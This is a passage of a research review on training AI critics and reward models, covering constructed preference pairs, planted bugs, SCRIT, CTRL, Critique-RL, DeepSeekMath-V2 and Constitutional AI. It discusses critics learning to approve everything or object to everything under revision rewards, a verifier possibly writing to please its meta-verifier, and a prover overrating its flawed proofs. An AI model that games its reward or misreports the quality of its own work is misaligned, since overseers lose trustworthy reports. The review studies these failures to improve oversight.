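The label can also be wrong. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges on damaged copies of good answers, states that the change must strictly lower the answer's quality. One of Wang and colleagues' examples doesn't meet this condition. The user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers do the same calculation and get 35%, but the chosen one calls the result a percentage difference and the rejected one calls it a percentage increase. In its critique, the judge says both answers are correct, then takes a point off the rejected one for its terminology. Training on this critique teaches the judge to invent a distinction. If such pairs favour no particular feature, their effect should average out over a large dataset, like other random label errors.

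### How the judge compared with one trained on human labels

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and about 20,000 questions people had asked a chatbot. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
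| Before training | 75.4% | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 83.9% | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Constructed pairs, round 5 | 88.3% | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6% | 96.9% | 70.0% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Human labels, round 4 | 87.0% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% |

The scores usually compared are 88.3% for the judge trained on constructed pairs, after five rounds of training, and 85.6% for the judge trained on human labels, after one. When the human-labelled judge also trained repeatedly, it reached 87.0%, which cuts the gap by about half. A scalar reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. Adding constructed pairs to the human labels made little difference. In a single round, the mixtures scored between 83.3% and 85.8%, against 85.6% for the labels alone.

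Most of the gain came in the first round, when Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote the critiques. Mixtral also wrote all the answers in the pairs, while Llama wrote the critiques from the second round on. When Llama wrote both the answers and the critiques in the first round, the judge reached 81.4% instead of 83.9%. Llama therefore gained six points from its own data alone, but Wang and colleagues report no later rounds for this version. Mixtral isn't clearly the stronger model, and it may have helped because it makes different mistakes from Llama.

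### What the judge did not learn

On MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbots' answers, the judge's agreement with human judgments rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, with all of the gain coming in the first round. By the fifth round, agreement had risen from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions but fallen from 78.8% to 75.2% on role play and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing. The judge improved more on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, also labelled by people, where its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

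RewardBench may show a larger gain because some of its pairs resemble the training pairs. Chat Hard, the section that improved most, takes about half of its pairs from LLMBar sets in which the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. Suppose training raises a judge's accuracy on such pairs from 70% to 95% and leaves it at 70% on all others. The judge will then score 82.5% on a test where half the pairs are of this kind, but only 72.5% in actual use if a tenth of the pairs are.

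The judge's reasoning score, by contrast, rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although all the training questions came from the reasoning category. A single round on human labels raised it to 86.7%. The judge learned to recognise the kind of fault that its training pairs contained, and a sound answer to a different question gives it little practice at finding a mistake halfway through a calculation. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues built pairs from failed and successful attempts at the same grade-school mathematics problems. One round on these raised reasoning to 83.0%, slightly more than altered questions did (81.6%), but left Chat Hard where it was before training.

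Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge called EvalPlanner on both kinds of pairs, using 17,588 altered-question pairs and 4,141 mathematics pairs. Mixtral again wrote the answers. EvalPlanner learned from the contrast between its correct and incorrect critiques instead of discarding the incorrect ones. It reached 93.9% on RewardBench, but its gain over Self-Taught Evaluators can't all be due to the method, because it also started from newer Llama models.

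The larger J1 judge, which trained on pairs from the same sources, also improved much more on questions with correct answers than on human preferences. Constructed pairs seem to teach relevance and correctness much better than taste. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences.

### A judge that used only its own outputs

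Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a judge of answers about images without using a second model. They started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which wrote the answers, introduced flaws into them and judged them.

For descriptions and other long answers, the model rewrote its own text to introduce errors. In one example, a downtown area with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys became a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. For questions with a short answer, Lin and colleagues had the model answer 16 times. The most common answer became the better one in the pair if it appeared at least five times, and a different answer picked at random became the worse one. The judge then compared each pair in both orders, and the pair stayed in the training set only if the judge picked the better answer both times.

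| Round | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety part of Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 49.9% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 51.9% | 28.9% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 53.8% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 53.9% | 32.9% |

The 11-billion-parameter judge's final score on VL-RewardBench was 53.8% in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 51%. The higher figure matches Llama-3.2-90B's 53.9%, but on Multimodal RewardBench the judge was still almost eight points behind the larger model.

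These scores are low in absolute terms. Both benchmarks consist of answer pairs, so guessing should score about 50%, and the judge started well below that on one of them. A judge that does worse than guessing probably has a consistent fault, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. The rule that it must be right in both orders directly counters that fault, so some of the improvement may come from correcting it. Lin and colleagues also used the two benchmarks to decide when to stop, which makes the final scores slightly optimistic.

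The critiques themselves appear to have improved. The share of the data that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43%. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later critique had better reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier one in 10%.

Safety scores hardly changed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to never having asked the model to write toxic or biased answers for the training pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' judge gained more than 16 points on safety after one round of training on reasoning questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama may already have had the knowledge to recognize safe answers and needed only training in judging, while the 11-billion-parameter one may have lacked that knowledge.

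### Why majority votes beat the answer key

The short-answer questions came with an answer key, so Lin and colleagues could also build pairs from answers known to be right and wrong. Surprisingly, the judge trained on majority-vote pairs did better, by an average of 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on questions about images.

The majority-vote set leads partly because it is larger. The judge and the majority vote come from the same model, so the judge's verdicts match the majority more often than they match the answer key, and more pairs pass the filter. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority-vote set to the size of the answer-key set, its lead shrank but did not disappear.

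They suggest that the rest of the lead arises because a correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one of their examples, the judge picked the correct answer for its style and overlooked a transcription error in the other. That could happen with either kind of pair, but it should happen more often on questions the model doesn't understand. If sound critiques reach the right verdict 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time, as in the earlier example of label filtering, then 88% of the critiques that pass the filter are sound on questions where 80% were sound before filtering, compared with 31% on questions where only 20% were. Filtering by the answer key keeps questions that the model gets right once in 16 attempts, whereas requiring five matching answers excludes many of them.

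When the model's most common answer is wrong, the majority-vote filter keeps critiques that support that answer, a problem these averages don't show.

### CriticGPT and bugs planted by people

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people insert the flaws. Their critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, reviews code written by ChatGPT. Both models started from the same checkpoint in the GPT-4 family, so the critic had no advantage from pretraining.

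Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as they would in a code review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which pushed them towards bugs that were hard to find. Next they ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and PPO trained the critic on the reward model's scores.

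CriticGPT needed a lot of human labour, but planting bugs in the code made the labels more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better. They agreed much more when they knew of a specific bug, because they could check whether each critique mentioned it. Planted flaws therefore partly solve the problem of judging critiques, since a judge can use them to check whether a critique found a particular fault, but not whether its other complaints are justified.

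CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many without CriticGPT's training. CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs than people did, but one person working with it reported fewer than it did alone.

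They did not train a policy with the critic's help, because the experiment would have cost too much. They assume that people who catch more bugs will give better labels and that better labels will produce a better policy. But they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Do planted flaws prepare a critic for natural ones?

Software testers faced this problem before language model researchers did. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that bugs inserted by a program may not look like those programmers make, and can be recognizable by details such as odd variable names. CriticGPT's planted bugs had no such obvious signs, since small models trained to tell altered code from unaltered code struggled to do so. But the planted bugs were more severe on average than those people had found in ChatGPT's unaltered code, and the critic learned not to report several types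 of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

Even so, training on planted bugs helped with natural ones. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. When McAleese and colleagues trained a critic only on unaltered code, it did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, at least according to GPT-4's ratings. They suspect that contractors' disagreements about unaltered code produced a poor reward model.

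People had already noticed the natural bugs in this test, so these bugs were probably easier to find than average. An early version of the critic did badly on harder bugs. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The critiques made no significant difference. A frontier developer most needs help with errors like these, which look right to both people and the model.

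Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested the objection. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a note that the step was wrong and then the correct step. They then gave the models solutions that broke off just after an error and checked whether the models flagged it. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

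| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 on Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 on multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 on multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the model often recognised an error without fixing it. It corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of cases it repeated the original mistake.

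The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues showed that their error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural mistakes digit for digit. But the generator put errors at random points in the solution, whereas a model makes a natural error at a step it misjudges as correct, and a model with nearly the same weights will probably misjudge that step too. A developer can't fix this just by planting a wider variety of errors.

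These were very small models, and they had to interrupt their own solution immediately after the error. There is evidence that a critic can do better when it reads a finished answer and writes at length about it. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One turned a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and the other criticised the step. The critic earned a point if it caught the error, and otherwise the first model did, so the planted errors had to become harder to detect as the critic improved.

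A planted step counted as an error only if another model reached the right final answer at least 75% of the time when it continued from the original step, and never when it continued from the altered one. This test removes superficial flaws, but it works only for problems with known answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on mistakes that people had marked in models' solutions. The game raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on the ProcessBench benchmark and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K, where a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.4%. But the critic had teachers at the start. The distilled R1 model wrote the critiques it was first trained on, GPT-4 shortened them, and Chen and colleagues filtered them using human labels for each step. The game hasn't been shown to work on a critic without this kind of initial training.

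Other projects get realistic flaws from a stronger model or from experts. *FormalRx* (2026), which looks for errors in translations of mathematics into formal language, used Claude Sonnet 4 to plant about 70,000 errors and kept about 52,500 after checks by a compiler and a second language model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection for testing critics, used experts to review flaws and sometimes rewrite them. A frontier developer could hire experts too, but it would have to use its own model in place of Claude.

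### Updating the pairs as the policy improves

Pairs built from an old policy's answers become less useful as the policy improves. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds new pairs in every round. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes difficult tasks, and a second copy, the solver, learns to answer them. A judge scores the answers and trains on two kinds of pair. In one, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

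The labels here rest on assumptions about which procedure works better, since nobody deliberately spoils an answer. Chu and colleagues checked them by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, ignoring ties. The solver beat the challenger in 87.9% of pairs at first and in about 66% later on. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time in the first three. Most of these labels were wrong because the solver wasn't yet good enough at the subtasks. In later rounds, the assembled answers won 70 to 80% of the time.

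This method comes closest to showing that gains can continue over many rounds and carry over to a policy. The 4-billion-parameter solver improved through all ten rounds. The table gives its average scores on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| Solver | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Trained with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
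| Trained with an updated judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a fixed judge, the solver improved about as much as it did with an updated judge for three rounds, then levelled off. Updating the judge added 4.4 points on open-ended tasks, but training with the fixed judge produced about 60% of the total gain there and more than 80% on checkable tasks. The fixed judge was an off-the-shelf Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice the solver's size, and had already been trained on a large set of preference data. It gives scores but writes no critiques. Chu and colleagues suggest that a critique-writing judge built from the same model as the solver could replace it, but they haven't tested this.

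## Can reference answers, tests and revisions train a critic?

Reference answers, tests and revisions can train a critic in mathematics and programming, where developers can check an answer without relying on another model's opinion. They can use the same check to score a critique, by seeing whether its verdict on the answer was right and whether a revision that follows its advice is correct. Critics trained this way find more errors than the same models did before training, but there is little evidence that they also become better judges of essays or advice.

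### Scoring a critique by its results

Suppose a user asks for a line of Python that finds the second-largest distinct number in a list. The policy writes `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the second number from the end. This works for `[3, 5, 8]`, but for `[3, 5, 5]` it returns 5 instead of 3.

Running this test tells the developer that the line is wrong. For a mathematics problem, comparing the final answer with an answer key would do the same job. A critique of the line can then earn two rewards:

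verdict reward = 1 if the critique's verdict on the original answer matches the check, otherwise 0

revision reward = 1 if the revised answer passes the check, otherwise 0

| Critique | Verdict reward | Revision reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. Repeated numbers count twice, so remove duplicates first." | 1 | 1 |
| "Wrong. Sort from largest to smallest instead." | 1 | 0 |
| "Correct, though removing duplicates would be tidier." | 0 | 1 |
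| "Correct." | 0 | 0 |

The verdict reward gives the first and second critiques the same score, even though the second's advice is useless. The revision reward gives the first and third the same score, even though the third approves a faulty program. Approving a faulty program would be a serious mistake in a reward model, because the policy would earn a high score for the fault.

Essays have no test to run, so a judge has to decide whether the revision is better. For one of its rewards, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) has a judge compare the two versions without seeing the critique. The reward is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse.

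### Learning with the solution in view

Language models often approve a wrong solution when they have nothing to compare it with. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this rubber-stamping. Their method, SCRIT, shows the critic a correct solution while it writes its training critiques. The critic is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and it learns as follows:

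1. Seven other models attempt 452,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The final answers determine which solutions count as correct.
2. The critic reads a correct solution and notes the main concepts and likely pitfalls. It then goes through a different solution step by step, stops at the first error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected version.
3. The same model checks the corrected version without the reference. The critique stays in the training set only if the model finds no errors.
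4. The model trains on the remaining critiques, with the reference removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to find the errors unaided.

About half of the 665,000 critiques passed the check in step 3, and Tang and colleagues trained on 170,000 of them. The first three rows below show how often the critic ended up with a correct solution. The last row shows an F1 score for locating and correcting the first error. The table includes OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, for comparison.

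| Test | Before training | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| The model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Locating errors (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

A frontier developer would care most about the third row, which has the smallest gain. Nearly all of that gain came from MMLU-STEM, one of the eight test sets, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. Accuracy on MATH fell from 83.6% to 82.5%. The model evidently learned to correct faults in other models' solutions more easily than faults in its own.

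Averaged over the first three tests, SCRIT raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.3% when the critic used a reference solution to write its training critiques. Without one, accuracy levelled off at about 55.1%. Tang and colleagues also had the model plant errors in correct solutions and then criticise them, which lowered accuracy to 49.0%. They found that the planted errors were mostly simple and repetitive, such as arithmetic slips.

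The check in step 3 relies on the model's own judgement and doesn't compare the corrected answer with the answer key. It still helped in a smaller run with 10,000 examples, where the F1 score was 40.2 with the check and 37.2 without it, slightly below the untrained model's score. The check also removed many critiques of hard problems, keeping 92% of critiques on grade-school problems but only 27% on olympiad problems. This probably did little harm, because training on easier problems improved error-finding more than training on harder ones.

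Both measures kept improving when Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds. They needed people only to supply problems with known answers, not to write or grade critiques. But a correct solution from another model can still contain an idea that the critic lacked. The developer of the strongest model could take references from the model's own successful attempts or from textbooks, though SCRIT used neither.

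### Learning from test results

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a critic of programs. The critic and the policy both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic is trained. The 18,820 training problems and their test cases came from competition websites.

In the first stage, the critic writes its critiques using hints based on test results. If a program passes, the hint is to keep the critique brief and positive. If it fails completely, the hint suggests starting again. If it fails in part, the critic is shown the error message and the failing case. The model then learns to write the same critiques without the hints, much as SCRIT's critic learns to work without the reference.

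The second stage uses GRPO. The critic writes several critiques of one program, and the policy revises the program once for each critique. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Feedback on the policy's first attempt | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
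| Test results only | 9.0% |
| Untrained critic | 8.4% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 10.7% |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.4% |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.8% |
| CTRL after both stages, five rounds of revision | 16.2% |

The trained critic helped as much without test results as the untrained critic did with them. It also did slightly better than GPT-4o. *Reward Engine* (2026) points out that prompting a model to try again can by itself explain gains that researchers attribute to critiques. The policy got a second attempt with both critics, so trying again can't explain the difference between them.

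The gains were smaller on other tests. A single critique from CTRL raised the share of problems solved from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on the easier MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that ran out of time also rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

CTRL could also help a stronger policy. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems on its first attempt, 21.0% after criticising its own programs and 23.0% after a critique from CTRL. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained Qwen critic (35.4%) than with CTRL (33.4%). Even when given test results, untrained critics with 7 or 14 billion parameters made policies of the same size worse, while one with 32 billion raised its policy's success rate by half.

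### Fixing wrong answers and sparing right ones

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with two rates. Let f be the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks. If the rates stay constant, the share of right answers eventually settles where the fixes balance the breakages:

long-run share of right answers = f / (f + b)

In their simulation, a strong critic has f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which gives 75%. A weak critic has f = 0.15 and b = 0.3, which gives 33%, however many rounds follow. A critic therefore has to recognise right answers and leave them alone, as well as give good advice.

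CTRL failed at this in its first stage, when it fixed programs for 3.5% of the problems but broke them for 3.0%, so it gained almost nothing. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 4.7% and 0.9%, but it hardly changed the critic's ability to tell passing programs from failing ones. The F1 score for that ability rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, when the hints were based on the true results, and then to 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

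### Why rewarding revisions can produce poor judges

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics of mathematical solutions only on the results of revisions. The critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong answers, but worse at judging the other kind.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and its critic can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. If the critic approves every answer, the policy changes nothing and 60 stay right. Suppose that if the critic objects to every answer, the policy fixes 12 of the 40 wrong ones but spoils 30 of the 60 right ones, leaving 42 right. With a reward of 1 for each answer that is right after the revision step, the critic receives 60 for approving everything and 42 for objecting to everything, so it learns to approve.

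Subtracting the original answer's score from the revision's doesn't help, because the original answer's score is the same for every critique of that answer and so can't change which critique gets the highest reward.

Xi and colleagues also tried a reward that favored corrections, giving a revision 1 if it fixed a wrong answer and 0.2 if it kept a right one. In the example, approving everything would now score 12 (60 × 0.2) and objecting to everything would score 18 (12 + 30 × 0.2), so the critic learns to object. In their experiments, the first two rewards produced overly cautious critics and the third produced an overly aggressive one.

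A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would earn more under all of these rewards. In the example, it would earn 72 when rewarded for right revisions, or 24 under the scheme that favours corrections. But none of these rewards directly scores the critic's verdicts. A correct verdict earns nothing if the policy then fails to fix the answer, and a mistaken one can still earn the full reward, as the third critique of the Python line did.

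Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns only the verdict reward. In the second, it earns

revision reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × distance from the first-stage critic

The distance is a KL divergence, which measures how far the critic's word probabilities have moved, so the last term discourages the critic from losing the judgement it has learned. Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but report that the results weren't sensitive to its value.

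The policy and the critic start from the same base model, either Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B. The policy first learns to revise answers in response to critiques and then stays fixed. For the initial experiments with the smaller model, the seed critiques came from that model's chat version, filtered by whether they led to correct revisions. After that, the critic depends on the answer keys of three mathematics datasets. It isn't clear which model wrote the 12,000 examples that taught the policy to revise, so a stronger model may have written them.

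The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions. The second method trains the critic to imitate the seed critiques, and STaR repeatedly trains it to imitate its own critiques that led to correct revisions. Retroformer and CTRL use reinforcement learning with rewards for revisions.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts, average |
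|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation of seed critiques | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| STaR | 54.1% | 80.5% | 57.9% | 74.3% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 84.6% |

In their abstract, Xi and colleagues report that Critique-RL gains 9.02 points, measured against having no critic. Its average lead over CTRL is 3.9 points in final accuracy and 9.1 in the accuracy of its verdicts. The method improves judgement more than it improves revisions, so the 9.02-point gain understates its usefulness for reward modelling.

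Experiments that removed parts of the method support this explanation. On MATH, the smaller critic gave correct verdicts 82.8% of the time. Without the verdict reward and the distance penalty in the second stage, this fell to 77.7%, and final accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.3%. Skipping the first stage lowered both figures slightly less, to 79.7% and 47.6%, because the second stage also rewards verdicts. Having a verdict reward at all therefore matters more than having both stages.

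A second round of both stages raised the smaller critic's final accuracy on MATH from 48.6% to 51.0% and the accuracy of its verdicts from 82.8% to 86.5%. This is evidence that the gains can continue after the first round, but it covers only one more round.

Using a critic also beat training the policy alone. After reinforcement learning on its own answers, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 49.8% on MATH, or 52.4% with a majority vote over three answers. Generating an answer, a critique and a revision takes roughly as much computation as generating three answers, but it scored 58.4%. The benefit was much smaller when the 7-billion-parameter critic reviewed a 72-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 79.1% to 80.3%.

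### A verifier, a checker and a prover

CTRL and Critique-RL improve individual answers but never train the policy on the critic's scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a critic's scores for mathematical proofs. A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check, so mathematicians first graded proofs written by an earlier DeepSeek model. They gave a rigorous proof 1, one with minor gaps 0.5 and one with a fatal error 0.

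A critic, which they call the verifier, learned to list a proof's problems and predict its grade:

score reward = 1 − |predicted grade − expert's grade|

Because this is a verdict reward, the verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while describing errors that aren't there. The mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades. The verifier then trained on the product of the verdict reward and the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct verdict based on invented errors received little reward.

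The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted proof grades as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and its scores were also the training reward, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier scores highly rather than better analyses.

The policy, or prover, writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, the reward is

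0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × score reward for the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment

Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0. If the prover's self-assessment gives it full marks, the prover receives no reward, because the score reward is also 0. If the self-assessment also gives the proof 0 and explains its flaws accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. Reporting errors therefore increases the prover's reward, but fixing them before it finishes increases it more. Shao and colleagues found that, before this training, the prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

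As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new graded proofs to maintain the generation-verification gap. In the last two training iterations, the models supplied all the grades. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checked any analysis that reported a problem. If enough analyses with the lowest grade passed this check, the proof received that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received full marks. Proofs that met neither condition would have gone to experts or been discarded.

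Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method relies on reported errors being easier to check than to find. Combining many unreliable searches can produce a more reliable grade, but if every search misses an error, the flawed proof gets full marks and the verifier learns to accept it.

Each round's prover also starts from the verifier, and from the second round the verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. In the competition tests, a single model did both. Given enough computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

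This is strong evidence that a critic can train a policy of about the same strength, at least on proofs. It doesn't show how much the automatic labels contributed. The model also generated up to 64 candidate proofs at a time, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, so training accounts for only part of the result.

### Mixing checkable and open-ended tasks

Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, extends the approach to creative writing and other tasks that have no definite answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against written criteria. Some criteria describe the general values Moonshot wants its assistant to have, and others are meant to prevent the policy from exploiting the critic. Human annotators wrote a third set for particular kinds of instruction.

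Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 as a critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the policy also works on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. Moonshot keeps training the critic on the current policy's answers to these tasks, which provide a reliable signal about which answers are right.

Moonshot expects this practice to improve the critic's judgement on open-ended tasks as well. This can't be confirmed from K2's overall performance, because the preference data, written criteria and checkable tasks all contributed to it.

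Other methods also revise the critic or its criteria. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), EvoRubrics trains a policy and a writer of grading criteria together, while RUBRIC ARROW alternates between training the criteria writer and the judge that applies the criteria. *Reward Engine* revises rewards more cautiously for AI agents that use tools. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases, and keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. Keeping the reward fixed prevents a faulty update from affecting the policy halfway through training, but the critic can't adapt to changes in the policy between updates.

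### Does the skill transfer to open-ended answers?

SCRIT tested transfer from mathematics to science. On a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, training on mathematics raised correction accuracy on science questions from 52.8% to 61.4%. Training on 10,000 critiques of science solutions raised it to 67.4%. Most of the gain from mathematics came from MMLU-STEM. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 29.5%.

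Critique-RL's judgement transferred less well than its final scores suggest. Xi and colleagues tested it on TheoremQA, whose questions cover mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. A 72-billion-parameter policy got 21.4% of them right, and the 7-billion-parameter critic judged its answers correctly 46.6% of the time. The rival critics scored between 21% and 23%, about what a critic would get by approving every answer, whereas rejecting every answer would have scored 78.6%. Critique-RL had made the critic less likely to approve unfamiliar answers, but it still approved far too many.

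CTRL's critic, trained only on programs, scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, a result Xie and colleagues describe as competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We can't tell from that score how much the training helped. JudgeBench covers more than programming but tests only correctness, so the score is little evidence of how well the critic judges matters of taste.

Xi and colleagues applied Critique-RL to an open-ended task, summarising news articles. The critic trained on summaries, so this did not test transfer. It learned to predict scores from an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale, and the revised summaries earned slightly higher scores from the same reward model. The method can therefore work without an answer key, but here the reward model served as a teacher.

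In the most direct test so far, Wang and colleagues trained their judge on grade-school mathematics pairs, which improved its reasoning score but not its accuracy on Chat Hard. They ran only one round on easy problems, so harder material might transfer better. For example, a critic that has learned to find gaps in olympiad proofs may also be better at finding gaps in a policy argument, but it would still have to learn from people which essays they prefer.

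## What happens when the model's own judgement is the only signal?

A policy can improve by training on verdicts from a model no stronger than itself. Repeating this training has improved the policy's answers for up to four rounds, but it improved the judge much less. In a longer run on mathematics problems, the policy ended up giving almost the same answer to every question. Most of these experiments also started with some human input, such as written rules or a few thousand examples.

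### Written principles instead of harm labels

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. They started from a model that human feedback had taught only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. In the first stage, this model corrected itself:

1. The model answers a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke it, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the purpose.
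2. The developers ask the model what is harmful about its answer. It writes a critique, saying that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It then repeats steps 2 and 3, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short written list, the constitution.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.

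In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the one that better fit a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a scalar reward model on the combined data, and used that reward model to train the policy.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human harm labels, but the comparison reflects more than who did the labelling. The crowdworkers who produced the older labels had rewarded evasive refusals, whereas those who compared the finished assistants were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They may have preferred the new assistant partly because its principles described that goal better than the older labels did.

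Revisions that followed a critique were less harmful than revisions the model wrote without one. But the critiques improved only the example answers in the first stage, because the reward model in the second stage was scalar.

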